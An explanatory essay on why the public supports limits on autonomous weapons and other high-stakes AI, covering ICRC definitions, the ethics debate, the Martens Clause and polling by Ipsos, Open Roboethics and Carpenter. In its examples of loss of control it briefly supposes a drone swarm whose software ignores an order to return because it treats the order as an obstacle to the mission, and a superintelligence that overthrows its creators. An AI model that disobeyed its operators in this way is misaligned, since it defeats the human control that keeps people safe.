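# Rogue machines or ordinary failure: why the public supports limits on autonomous weapons and other high-stakes AI

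## What is being restricted and what people object to

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and most people surveyed in international polls by Ipsos oppose them. Many people also want limits on civilian AI that takes part in serious decisions: driverless cars, software that advises doctors on diagnoses or judges on bail and sentences, and the general AI models behind chatbots, which can do tasks their makers never listed. Opponents have different reasons, which call for different rules. Someone who fears that a weapon will hit the wrong vehicle may come to accept it if tests show that it seldom does, but such tests don't address the objection that no machine should decide who dies.

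### Weapons that choose their targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and it attacks when they match a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a certain type of tank. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance what or whom it will strike, or exactly when and where. Such weapons do not need AI, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude examples. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that somebody chose, and it treats software that only advises a human decision-maker as a separate subject. The UN's expert group on these weapons has provisionally settled on similar wording in its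 *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

A remote-controlled armed drone has no pilot on board, but a person at a screen picks the target and fires. Alex Leveringhaus (2022) sets out the usual terms in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. The drone's operator is "in the loop" and makes each decision to use force. The operator of an "on-the-loop" weapon supervises it and can override it. An "out-of-the-loop" weapon has no operator after launch. A weapon can have a human supervisor and still be autonomous, as long as it needs no approval before it fires.

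The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a clear case of an autonomous weapon. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles while it looks for something to hit. IAI's *HARPY* brochure (2025) advertises "a fully autonomous and independent weapon system" that searches for enemy radars, identifies them and destroys them. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with the HARM, a missile that attacks the same kind of target at a person's direction. A HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and 55 miles before it detonates, while a Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. The person who launches a Harpy chooses a region and a kind of target, but which radar it attacks depends on what it finds there.

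The Harpy targets equipment, as do most autonomous weapons now in service. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Campaigners worry most about weapons that target people, which are still largely a prospect but may not be a distant one. The ICRC sees militaries loosening these constraints, and *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Kevin Jon Heller, 2023) lists Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh among the places where forces have used weapons with a fully autonomous attack mode.

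### Five concerns in three families

Five concerns recur in the debate: loss of control, hacking, error, accountability and dignity. They fall into three groups, depending on whether the machine goes rogue, fails in an ordinary way, or is objectionable even when it works.

A rogue machine is a system that stops obeying its operators or pursues aims they did not give it. An example of this kind of loss of control would be a drone swarm that ignores an order to return because its software has come to treat the order as an obstacle to the mission.

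Ordinary, or mundane, failures can happen without a machine going rogue. Error means that the weapon hits something it should not. In an example from the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a civilian car has the shape that triggers a strike meant for military vehicles. Hacking means that an outsider takes control, as when an enemy breaks into a drone's software and turns it on the troops who launched it. Accountability is the worry that harm will occur and nobody will answer for it. The ICRC imagines a weapon that strikes a civilian bus. Investigators would normally question the person who fired and the officer who gave the order, but neither of them chose the bus as the target.

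Philosophers call this last case an accountability gap or responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made an early version of the argument by asking who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon takes part in an atrocity. Whether the gap exists is disputed. Leveringhaus replies that commanders who launch an unpredictable weapon know that it may misapply force and choose to impose that risk on the people nearby. He adds that states can pay for wrongs that no superior ordered, as the United States did after the American soldier Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered Afghan civilians. Heller considers the gap "significantly overstated". These replies show that somebody could be held responsible for the bus but not that anybody would be, which may matter more to a worried member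 of the public.

The dignity objection is that death by a machine's decision wrongs the victim even if the machine makes no mistake. On this view, a weapon might correctly identify an enemy soldier, kill him as the law of war allows, and still wrong him because no person considered the value of his life. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, held that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Heller answers that people make the decision to kill, because the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people wrote. Leveringhaus doubts the objection because soldiers in combat have no moral claim against intentional attack, so it is hard to say how being killed by an autonomous weapon wrongs them if being killed with a rifle does not.

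The objections in these families can be divided more simply into principled and conditional ones. A principled objection would remain even if the machine performed perfectly, while a conditional objection depends on how the machine performs or how people use it. Some papers call these "non-contingent" and "contingent", and Heller draws much the same line between "deontological" and "consequentialist" arguments. The dignity objection is principled. Worries about error and hacking are conditional, and so is the fear of a rogue machine, since it would go away if a system could be shown never to disobey. One person can hold both kinds of objection, which partly explains why opinion is hard to interpret.

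Civilian AI fits the scheme less well. Unlike a weapon, which is designed to do harm, a driverless car or a diagnostic program does harm when it fails, so the dignity objection has to take another form. For example, a defendant might accept that a risk score is accurate and still insist that a human judge hear the case.

### Where the concerns blur

"Loss of control" is the most ambiguous term. In films it means that machines revolt, but it can also mean a malfunction. People attacked by a swarm that disregards its orders can't tell whether its software has acquired a new aim or its radio has broken. An intermediate case is a weapon whose machine-learning software changes after activation, so that its user can no longer predict what it will do. The ICRC describes this as a lack of control over the weapon's effects, though the weapon may not have rebelled or malfunctioned.

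The phrase has another meaning in diplomacy, where it often refers to a weapon that works exactly as its designers intended. When the ICRC warns of a loss of "human control and judgement in decisions over life and death", it means that no person picks the target. The physicist Mark Gubrud made a similar point in Popular Science's *The International Community Is About To Debate Killer Robots*. You may have programmed the system and be satisfied with its choices, he said, "but you are not controlling it when it makes those decisions". By his standard, every autonomous weapon is beyond control once it starts choosing. A poll respondent who ticks "loss of control" could therefore belong to any of the three families, and nobody can tell which without a follow-up question.

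Other kinds of objection overlap too. A hacked weapon disobeys its operators, as a rogue one does, but a human enemy controls it. The accountability objection can also be one of principle. Leveringhaus reports a version of the argument on which killing in war is permissible only if someone can answer for it. Anyone who accepts that premise would object to a weapon whose killings no one could answer for, even if it had made no mistakes.

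The differences matter most when somebody has to write a rule.

| Concern | Family | Rule that would satisfy it | Would perfect performance remove the concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control (rogue machine) | Machine goes rogue | A stop mechanism that works whatever the system is doing, or a cap on its capability | Yes |
| Hacking | Ordinary failure | Security standards, with tests by people who try to break in | Yes |
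| Error | Ordinary failure | Accuracy tests before use, with a limit on the error rate | Yes |
| Accountability | Ordinary failure | A named person who answers for each use | Mostly, since there would be no wrongful harm to answer for |
| Dignity | Act is wrong even if the machine works | A ban regardless of performance | No |

A ban would answer the objection in every row, though it would go further than many conditional objectors think necessary. People who disagree about what is wrong with autonomous weapons can therefore campaign for the same treaty. The ICRC's proposal to prohibit weapons that target people directly rests on more than one of these objections. Its legal argument is that a person's protected status can change in the moments before a strike, as when a soldier surrenders, and its explainer adds that leaving such killing to software is dehumanising. The accountability rule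 has some support in the UN draft. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* statement (2026), from the main campaign coalition, welcomes a line in the draft saying, in effect, that responsibility cannot pass to machines, though the line does not identify which officer is responsible.

Many campaigners and governments ask for "meaningful human control", the demand that a person understand, supervise and be able to stop a system's use of force, and answer for it. The phrase covers several concerns at once. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, notes that a weapon which must wait for human guidance loses two of its main military advantages, speed and the ability to fight where communications fail. Heller would replace human control with "meaningful human certification", under which people vouch for the weapon before its use. That could satisfy someone worried about error, but not someone who thinks a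 person should make each decision to kill.

### Why public opinion has legal weight

Elected governments have reason to heed public opinion on any subject, and with weapons they may also have a legal reason. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Talks continue under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 its members gave their experts two more years of drafting but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Where no specific rule applies, lawyers turn to the Martens Clause, which Human Rights Watch (2018) describes as asking states to give up any weapon that offends against basic humanity or "the dictates of public conscience".

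The Martens Clause first appeared in the preamble to a Hague Convention of 1899 and recurs in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. Theodor Meron, in *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience* (2000), traces its later use in the Nuremberg cases and at the International Court of Justice. Its legal force is contested, and Sparrow sets out three readings in a 2017 post on the ICRC's blog. Powerful states tend to prefer a narrow reading, on which the clause only confirms that customary law still binds them. A moderate reading uses it to guide the interpretation of existing treaties. On the broad reading, which human rights organisations favour, it is a source of law in its own right, so public conscience could make a weapon illegal where no treaty mentions it.

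Polls matter mainly under the broad reading. Human Rights Watch argues that the opinions of the public and of governments reveal the dictates of public conscience, and cites surveys in which most respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Its earlier report *Losing Humanity*, as quoted by the blog Duck of Minerva, conceded that there was no consensus and asked states to take account of the many people who find the idea shocking. According to the political science site Good Authority, opponents of a ban reply that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easy to manipulate to serve as a legal standard.

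Sparrow, who favours a ban, shares some of these doubts. In his post, he says that nobody has a reliable way to poll the whole world, that answers change with the wording of the question, and that few respondents know much about weapons that were then mostly hypothetical. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusion of a wide and open debate in which people must give reasons. He thinks only the second should count under the clause.

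Sparrow's moral argument relies more on what people feel. In *Robots and Respect* he starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war a fighter must treat the enemy as a person, which requires some relation between killer and killed. Sparrow allows that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may have such a relation with the people it kills, as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates presumably does. The lack of a human decision at the last moment therefore does not by itself show that the killing is disrespectful. But what counts as respect depends partly on shared convention. Mutilating a corpse, for example, is a war crime because of what it expresses, even though the dead soldier feels no pain. Sparrow holds that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for the life it takes. If so, their revulsion is evidence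 that the act really is disrespectful, and states may ban the weapons as evil in themselves. He admits that his case is "much weaker than critics might prefer" because it rests on convention.

The replies attack different steps of the argument. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in a response to Sparrow, call the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Leveringhaus distrusts the appeal to revulsion. Responding to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who called the weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019, he warns that a "yuck factor" is a poor guide because people recoil from harmless things and feel nothing at some grave wrongs.

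The philosopher Richard Dean argued in 2022 that revulsion at autonomous weapons is a reason not to use them, but a weak one that a real prospect of saving lives could override. He grants that flouting a widespread convention of respect sends a message of disrespect, even where the convention has no good basis. For example, if an enemy believed that copper contaminates the soul, that belief would be a reason to use ammunition without copper if it worked equally well. But that reason would give way if copper bullets could end the war sooner with much less suffering.

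Dean also questions whether the revulsion is as common as Sparrow supposes. The 2013 survey behind Sparrow's claim found that a majority of respondents opposed the weapons but did not ask them why. Some may have been pacifists, some may have doubted the software, and others may have disliked a widening gap between rich and poor armies. Sparrow's argument depends on people objecting to killing by machine itself. Opposition based on doubts about the software gives states a reason to test it, but is not evidence that killing by machine is disrespectful.

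## Polls that ask opponents to pick their reasons

The simplest way to find out why people oppose autonomous weapons is to show opponents a list of reasons and ask them to tick the ones they share. The market research company Ipsos did this in 2018 and again in 2020–21 for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots. Both times, two-thirds of opponents ticked a moral objection, making it the most common reason. This is the main polling evidence that people object to killing by machine as such, but it depends heavily on what Ipsos asked and who answered.

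### Three polls with nearly the same question

Ipsos has run three polls on fully autonomous weapons with similar wording. It told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' "strategic, legal and moral implications", that they could select and attack targets without human intervention, and that they differed from current drones, whose targets humans choose. It then asked how people felt about the use of such weapons in war. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) describes the text as common to all three polls, but Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, says the 2017 wording was slightly revised in 2018.

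| Fieldwork | Countries | Adults interviewed | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 or 24 | 11,500 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| November–December 2018 | 26 | 18,795 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 28 | 20,505 | 61% or 62% | 21% | 17% |

The sources disagree on some of these numbers. For the latest poll, Ipsos reports 61% opposed, while Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong* report 62% and a smaller sample of nearly 19,000. For the first poll, Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons* lists 24 countries, one more than Human Rights Watch counts, and the country samples it describes add up to about 18,000 people, well above its stated total. The one-point difference in opposition changes little. It matters more that Human Rights Watch announced the 2018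 result as opposition to developing the weapons, when the question was about using them in war.

Human Rights Watch took the rise in opposition from 56% to 61% as a sign that the public was hardening against the weapons. The three countries that joined in 2018 (Colombia, Israel and the Netherlands) can't explain the rise, since opposition in them also averaged 61%. But opinion in some countries shifted much more. Between the first two polls, opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. Between the second and the third, it rose by 16 points in Brazil and fell by 12 in France, from 59% to 47%. Ipsos estimates that national results are precise to within 3.5 points either way for a sample of 1,000 and 5 points for a sample of 500, so chance alone is unlikely to explain shifts of this size. Many respondents may never have thought about the subject before, which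 would make their answers easy to change.

The overall figure is also an average that gives each country equal weight, so India, where 56% supported the weapons in 2020–21, counted as much as Hungary, where 70% opposed them. In ten of the 28 countries, including India, China and Brazil, the online respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

### What opponents ticked

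In the two later polls, Ipsos then asked opponents "which of the following concerns you?" and let them tick several answers. The last column of the table below converts their answers into percentages of the whole sample, using the campaign's figure of 62% opposed.

| Reason on the list | Opponents, 2018 | Opponents, 2020–21 | All respondents, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill | 66% | 66% | about 41% |
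| They would be unaccountable | 54% | 53% | about 33% |
| They would be subject to technical failures | 45% | 42% | about 26% |
| They would be illegal | 21% | 24% | about 15% |

Ipsos gave the list of reasons only to opponents of the weapons, who made up 62% of respondents. Of these opponents, 66% chose the moral objection, so about 41% of all respondents both opposed the weapons and chose that reason. Only about one in four opposed them and chose technical failures. These percentages are minimums for how many respondents shared each worry, because those who supported the weapons or were unsure may also have worried about malfunctions.

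The two-thirds of opponents who ticked the moral concern were not necessarily giving their main reason, because the question allowed any number of concerns. Human Rights Watch nevertheless described the answers as what concerned opponents "the most". In 2018, opponents ticked about two concerns each. In 2020–21, 53% of opponents ticked accountability, so at most 47% could have ticked only the moral concern. That is no more than 29% of all respondents, and the real number could be much lower. The others who ticked the moral concern gave at least one more reason, and the published totals don't show which reason mattered more to them.

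Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019) gives the 2018 answers by country. The concern that autonomous weapons cross a moral line ranked first on its own in 18 of the 26 countries. Accountability ranked first in six (Argentina, Colombia, India, Israel, Mexico and Turkey). Technical failure ranked first in Peru and tied for first with the moral concern in Brazil.

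| Opponents in | Moral line | Unaccountable | Technical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 85% | 64% | 26% |
| Great Britain | 77% | 48% | 60% |
| United States | 70% | 36% | 19% |
| Australia | 68% | 65% | 65% |
| Peru | 62% | 66% | 72% |
| Argentina | 58% | 76% | 48% |
| Brazil | 54% | 32% | 54% |
| Turkey | 54% | 56% | 17% |
| Israel | 50% | 77% | 41% |

It is hard to say how much of this variation is real. Technical failures worried 65% of opponents in Australia and 17% in Turkey, but the Turkish sample did not represent the whole country. Neither did the sample in Brazil, where 32% chose accountability, compared with 76% in Argentina. Translation may play a part, since a word like "unaccountable" does not have an exact equivalent in every language, but it can hardly explain the gap between British opponents, 60% of whom chose technical failures, and American ones, 19% of whom did.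 American opponents chose fewer reasons overall, about 1.6 each against 2.2 in Britain, which accounts for some of the gap but not most of it. The release also gives the overall share for accountability as 54% in one table and 48% in another, although the country figures fit 54%.

### A poll that allowed only one answer

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, made people choose a single reason. Open Roboethics initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports on an online survey in 14 languages that drew 1,002 respondents. One question asked for the main reason to reject the weapons, and offered these choices:

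- the risk of the technology falling into the wrong hands is too great
- humans should always make life-and-death decisions
- it is uncertain who will be responsible when things go wrong
- the weapons will cost more lives than they save
- the technology will not be reliable enough to trust
- there are no valid reasons
- some other reason

The researchers took the reasons from an earlier study in which people had explained their views on robots in writing. The Open Roboethics Institute's *ORi Statement to the United Nations CCW* (2015), which AJung Moon delivered to diplomats in Geneva, reports that the most popular reason, with 34%, was that humans should always decide. No other reason drew more than 20%, but the four practical reasons, such as the technology being unreliable or falling into the wrong hands, together drew a little over half of the answers. The principled objection came first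 partly because the practical ones divided the remaining answers. A list with one broad option about danger and misuse might have produced a different top answer.

The initiative also asked everyone, including people who favoured the weapons, for the main reason to reject them, which need not be their own. A supporter could have named the opposing argument that seemed strongest, so the answers measure which objection people find most persuasive, and only indirectly why opponents reject the weapons.

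In the same survey, 67% of respondents said that all types of autonomous weapon should be banned, but only 56% said that the weapons should be neither developed nor used. The question behind the 67% figure asked people to suppose that some types would be banned and to say which ones, though they could answer "none".

Anyone who came across the survey could take it, and the initiative invited participants to share the link. More than a third of respondents were in the United States and Canada, and the average age was 34. Open Roboethics initiative's *2015 Report* (2015) acknowledges that it did not collect representative numbers from all 54 countries. The percentages therefore describe the people who answered, not world opinion. Moon gave the diplomats a similar caution when she said that no single survey measures the public conscience.

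### Fears that were not on the list

Neither list mentioned a machine that escapes control. Ipsos' 2018 list also left out hacking and the killing of civilians by mistake, and its remaining options were cost, "something else" and "I don't know". Open Roboethics' "wrong hands" option could include hacking, but it also covers theft by terrorists or sale to a dictator. A respondent whose main fear was a drone swarm that ignores its orders had to choose a related answer, such as technical failures, or "something else", as 9% of opponents did in 2018. That low share doesn't show that few people fear rogue machines, because people tend to pick a listed answer rather than supply their own. These polls therefore provide little evidence on whether opponents worry more about rogue machines or ordinary failure.

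Even the reasons on the list can mean several things. *Most Dutch against killer robots*, from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains the accountability answer as a worry that no one could be held responsible if something went wrong. But "they'd be unaccountable" could also describe a weapon that answers to nobody, which is close to a loss of control. The moral item, "machines should not be allowed to kill", is broader still, because almost any opponent could agree with it, including someone who opposes the weapons only because machines make too many mistakes. Some of the 66% may therefore object only conditionally, and the dignity objection may be less common than the figure suggests.

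Polls that ask only opponents for their reasons also miss the worries of people who support a technology. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, surveyed a random sample of 4,010 British adults in late 2022 about 17 uses of AI. Respondents could pick concerns whether or not they liked the technology. Nearly nine in ten thought that using AI to detect the risk of cancer was beneficial, yet 56% worried about relying on it too heavily in place of professional judgement. Asking only opponents would have missed most of that worry. In the same survey, 71% of those asked about autonomous weapons were concerned about them.

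The wording before a question can also steer the answers. Jason Millar and AJung Moon, who both worked on the Open Roboethics poll, warn against naming a popular mission in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If a pollster asks whether the government should use autonomous weapons to guard against terrorism, people can answer from their feelings about terrorism without thinking about the weapon. Millar and Moon note that people could still answer if the question replaced the weapons with "phased cyclotrons", a technology they would know nothing about. Mentioning terrorists may also provoke anger, which makes people more punitive, and describing a robot as a guardian may lead people to think of it as a person. But a question with no explanation leaves people to imagine the Terminator.

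By these standards the Ipsos question is fairly good, because it describes the weapons without naming an enemy or a mission. However, its introduction mentions "legal and moral implications" shortly before opponents see a list that includes a legal objection and a moral one. This may have brought those objections to mind, but Ipsos did not test the effect by giving some respondents a different introduction. Wording does not always matter. Millar and Moon report that the political scientist Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of Americans found no difference between the phrases "killer robots" and "fully autonomous weapons".

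Millar and Moon say that open questions would have suited their poll better than a fixed list of reasons, but that translating the answers was impractical. They also acknowledge that the lists could have influenced respondents' final view on whether anyone should develop or use the weapons, because respondents saw the lists first.

The sponsor of the Ipsos polls wants a ban, and its interest shows most clearly in the choice of questions. Ipsos' published results include reasons for opposing autonomous weapons but none for supporting them. Open Roboethics asked for both. Of its respondents, 18% said the main reason to support the weapons was to protect soldiers from physical harm, and 32% saw no valid reason to prefer them to remotely operated ones. Nothing in the Ipsos releases suggests that the company altered its methods to please the sponsor, and the releases include the question, the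 samples and the unfavourable results from India.

### What the polls are good for

Few other surveys cover so many countries. All but two of those that Millar and Moon reviewed covered only the United States, while Ipsos interviewed people in several countries whose governments had resisted a treaty. In the 2020–21 poll, majorities opposed the weapons in Russia (58%), the United States (55%) and Israel (53%), according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The overall share of opponents choosing each reason hardly changed in two years, although Ipsos had raised the upper age limit from 64 to 74 and added two countries. The moral reason stayed at 66%, and none of the other three moved by more than three points. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one sample, but a missing option would have distorted both polls in the same way.

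The moral objection also came first when Open Roboethics used different wording and allowed only one choice. The two surveys suggest that when people choose from a list, the most common single objection is that machines should not decide who dies. They don't show that most opponents would still object to a weapon that performed perfectly.

Polls about a ban provide even less evidence about people's reasons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported a YouGov survey in ten European countries in which 73% of respondents wanted their government to work towards an international ban on autonomous weapons, but the question did not cover their reasons.

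Ipsos has since run another poll of similar size for the organisation Lex International, interviewing 20,025 adults in September and October 2024 about developing autonomous weapons as well as using them. The announcement, *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), gives the method but no results, so the 2020–21 poll still appears to be the latest published breakdown of opponents' reasons on this scale. A newer survey in nine countries, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), measures principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions, but not opposition that depends on outcomes.

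## Reasons in people's own words and the influence of science fiction

When people write their own reasons, they can mention fears that Ipsos left off its list, such as a machine escaping control. In 2013, Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 Americans for their reasons in this way. Very few opponents of autonomous weapons wrote about a robot uprising, and most gave moral or humanitarian reasons. Films like *The Terminator* might still have influenced those answers, and researchers have since looked for such influence in an experiment, a four-country survey and long interviews.

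### What Americans wrote in 2013

*US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reports the wording of a survey that YouGov ran online in May 2013. Respondents read that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons able to make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend towards using such weapons in war. Of all respondents, 55% opposed it, including 39% who opposed it strongly, while 26% were in favour and 18% were unsure. A second question described a campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to take a life. The campaign was supported by 53% of respondents, and 28% were unsure.

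Carpenter's results sheet lists only these two questions, but she also asked people to explain their feelings in their own words. If this is the 2013 survey Sparrow relied on, Dean was wrong to complain that nobody had asked opponents for their reasons.

Soldiers opposed the weapons more than civilians did. According to the university's release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 73% of active-duty troops opposed them, and 65% were strongly opposed. Opposition was 63% among veterans and 62% among people with family in the military. Yet supporters' most common written reason was that the weapons would protect American troops. Active-duty troops make up less than 1% of American adults, so the survey can't have reached many of them, and their figure is much less certain than the others.

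To count reasons in free text, a researcher assigns a label, or code, to each passage that expresses a particular reason. Carpenter's first count covered about 500 comments, half of the total. If that half was typical, about 275 of them came from opponents. She published the result as a tag cloud, which shows how often each code occurred. She described it in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* and again in 2014 for Good Authority. Her descriptions rank the reasons roughly, without percentages.

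| Reason opponents gave | How common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot match human judgement | The most frequent reason in 2013 | "Robots can't understand what they're doing" |
| Humanity, moral conscience, harm to civilians | Three of the four commonest codes in 2014 | "Killing should be subject to conscience" |
| Accountability | Many comments | A commander with nobody watching the damage is "washing your hands of the pain" |
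| Error or malfunction | Many comments in 2013, "some" in 2014 | The technology could backfire |
| Loss of human control | Among the concerns in the first summary, unranked | "Divorcing human intervention" from what the machines do |
| Hacking, or use by a tyrant | Some comments | Terrorists break into the weapons |
| Fear or disgust | A significant number | "It's creepy and inhumane" |
| Robot uprising | A very small number | |

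Carpenter concluded that the vast majority of opponents had moral or humanitarian reasons. She was separating morality from self-interest, because the Martens Clause appeals to conscience, rather than separating principled objections from conditional ones. Her scheme counts harm to foreign civilians as a moral concern, but a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a fighter would remove that concern. One former soldier wrote that a human could see that supposed enemy fighters were really a group of children, and that a machine could not. He was objecting at least partly to the machine's inability to recognize them. The person who wrote that killing should be subject to conscience would probably object to an accurate machine too. Like the polls, the comments show that morality is prominent among people's reasons, but many of the moral reasons are also worries about mistakes.

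Supporters and undecided respondents also wrote comments. Advocates of autonomous weapons often argue that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, but almost no supporters in the survey made that case. Many of the undecided leaned towards caution. One wanted more information but thought there was too much room for error, adding, "Or the terminator in real life."

### What open answers miss

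Carpenter thinks open questions are the right way to learn why people hold a view. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), she argues that pollsters who supply a scenario can get almost any answer they like, and that they should instead ask a plain question and let people bring in the context when they explain their answers. She was criticising an experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who had raised support for autonomous weapons by telling some respondents that the weapons were more effective or would protect American troops.

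Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that open questions have faults too, because many people have no settled opinion about a weapon they have barely heard of and may give unstable answers. Others lack the words or the background to explain themselves. Moral attitudes are especially hard to articulate because they are often unconscious. Horowitz, like Dean, also pointed out that some opponents may simply dislike all weapons.

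If Horowitz is right about moral attitudes, Carpenter's count may understate them. Someone who feels that killing by machine is wrong may write about malfunctions because that objection is easier to defend. Comments such as "It's sick" are hard to interpret. Carpenter reads them as signs of the shocked conscience that the Martens Clause refers to, but someone who is simply frightened could write the same words.

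An open answer also records what comes to mind first. A person who writes about civilians may also worry about hacking without adding it, so each count is a minimum. This applies to the robot uprising too, which some people may also leave out because it sounds silly. Polls on human extinction avoid that problem because they include a question about it, but they don't show whether anyone would have thought of it unprompted.

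The results also depend on how the coder classifies each comment. "Humans can make decisions and think critically" could count as a comment about judgement or about humanity, and another opponent's fear of "surrendering all consideration of right and wrong" might belong under conscience or loss of control. Carpenter called her coding preliminary and warned that the results might change. She presented them to diplomats in Geneva while working as a consultant to Article 36, a disarmament group allied with the campaign for a ban, though she said she was there to show that researchers could measure the public conscience, not to take a side. A coder with other sympathies might have coded more of the comments as concerns about error.

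### The "killer robots" label

Critics of the campaign thought its vocabulary was producing the fear. Duck of Minerva quotes Gregory McNeal, who accused Human Rights Watch in *Forbes* of using "scare tactics" to simplify a complex issue. The label may matter, because people readily treat robots as if they had minds. Millar and Moon describe an experiment in which participants chatted with a friendly robot called Robovie, which then wrongly denied them a $20 prize. Half said Robovie was conscious, and 73% believed it could think. They held it less responsible than they would a person but more responsible than a vending machine. Calling a weapon a robot might lead people to picture an agent with intentions of its own.

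Carpenter tested this by wording the questions differently for each half of her sample. On the first question, 500 people read about "robotic weapons" and 500 about "lethal robots". On the second, half read about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons and half about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The small differences in the answers were within the margin of error. She concluded that the campaign was channelling a fear that people already had.

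The result is good evidence that the campaign's name does not create much of its support, but weaker evidence that people would oppose the weapons just as much if they read a description without robots in it. The phrase "killer robots" appeared only in the question about the campaign, after people had said how they felt about the weapons. On the earlier question, both groups read some form of the word "robot" and the same account of machines that fire without a human in the loop, which may be alarming under any name. With only 500 people for each version, the test could also have missed a real difference of five points.

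Kevin Young and Carpenter later tested the influence of films in a 2018 paper, which they summarise for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a long list of hit films and television series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered this question before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half afterwards. If film images drive opposition, those who had just been thinking about films should have opposed the weapons more.

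On average, neither asking about films first nor using the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on opposition to autonomous weapons. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and this link was stronger when the film questions came first. The effect was confined to the most devoted viewers.

People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways, so the link between viewing and opposition does not show that films caused the opposition. The effect of question order is better evidence because Young and Carpenter controlled the order, though the effect appeared only in a small part of the sample. The result on wording may not independently confirm the 2013 one. Both tests involved 1,000 Americans, and Young and Carpenter call the earlier result an exploratory analysis, so the two may draw on the same interviews.

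A reminder is also a weak test of the effect of decades of films. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Testing this would require adults who had never encountered the idea of a murderous robot. The closest practical substitute is to expose people to new fiction and measure what changes. Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, did this with dystopian stories in three experiments. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics, as many had assumed they would. Fiction can therefore change opinions, though not always the expected ones. The experiments did not concern weapons.

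### Four stories in four countries

In *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024) asked people which stories had influenced them, rather than reminding them of films and testing whether their views changed. YouGov surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents read short descriptions of four stories, adapted from Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal's catalogue of eight common stories about AI, which was based on some 300 mostly English-language works.

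| Story | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Dominance | AI makes smarter weapons, which can attack and can also protect the people who made them |
| Uprising | A malevolent superintelligence becomes more powerful than humans and overthrows its creators |
| Alienation | AI raises the question of what it means to be human, and whether machines can learn it |
| Gratification | AI serves people as a friend, guardian or servant |

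Most people knew all four stories. The dominance story had influenced the most people in every country, and the uprising story came second everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. In Japan, 34% said none of the stories had shaped their thinking, compared with 9% in India.

Dominance's first-place ranking is a poor measure of films' influence because its description is close to an ordinary account of military research, and anyone who follows the news about drones could have picked it. Still, the answers suggest that an uprising is not the main story people connect with military AI, even in the United States, where many of the films come from.

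Respondents could then write about anything important that the four stories had overlooked. No single theme dominated in any country, but many Americans mentioned malfunction and AI in the hands of the wrong people. Some French respondents thought malicious use almost inevitable, given what people have done with earlier inventions. Others described something like an uprising, in which the makers of AI "will no longer be masters of what they have created". Several Japanese respondents objected to war itself, the kind of answer Horowitz warned about. Indian respondents were the most positive, and some wrote that AI would help their army protect people.

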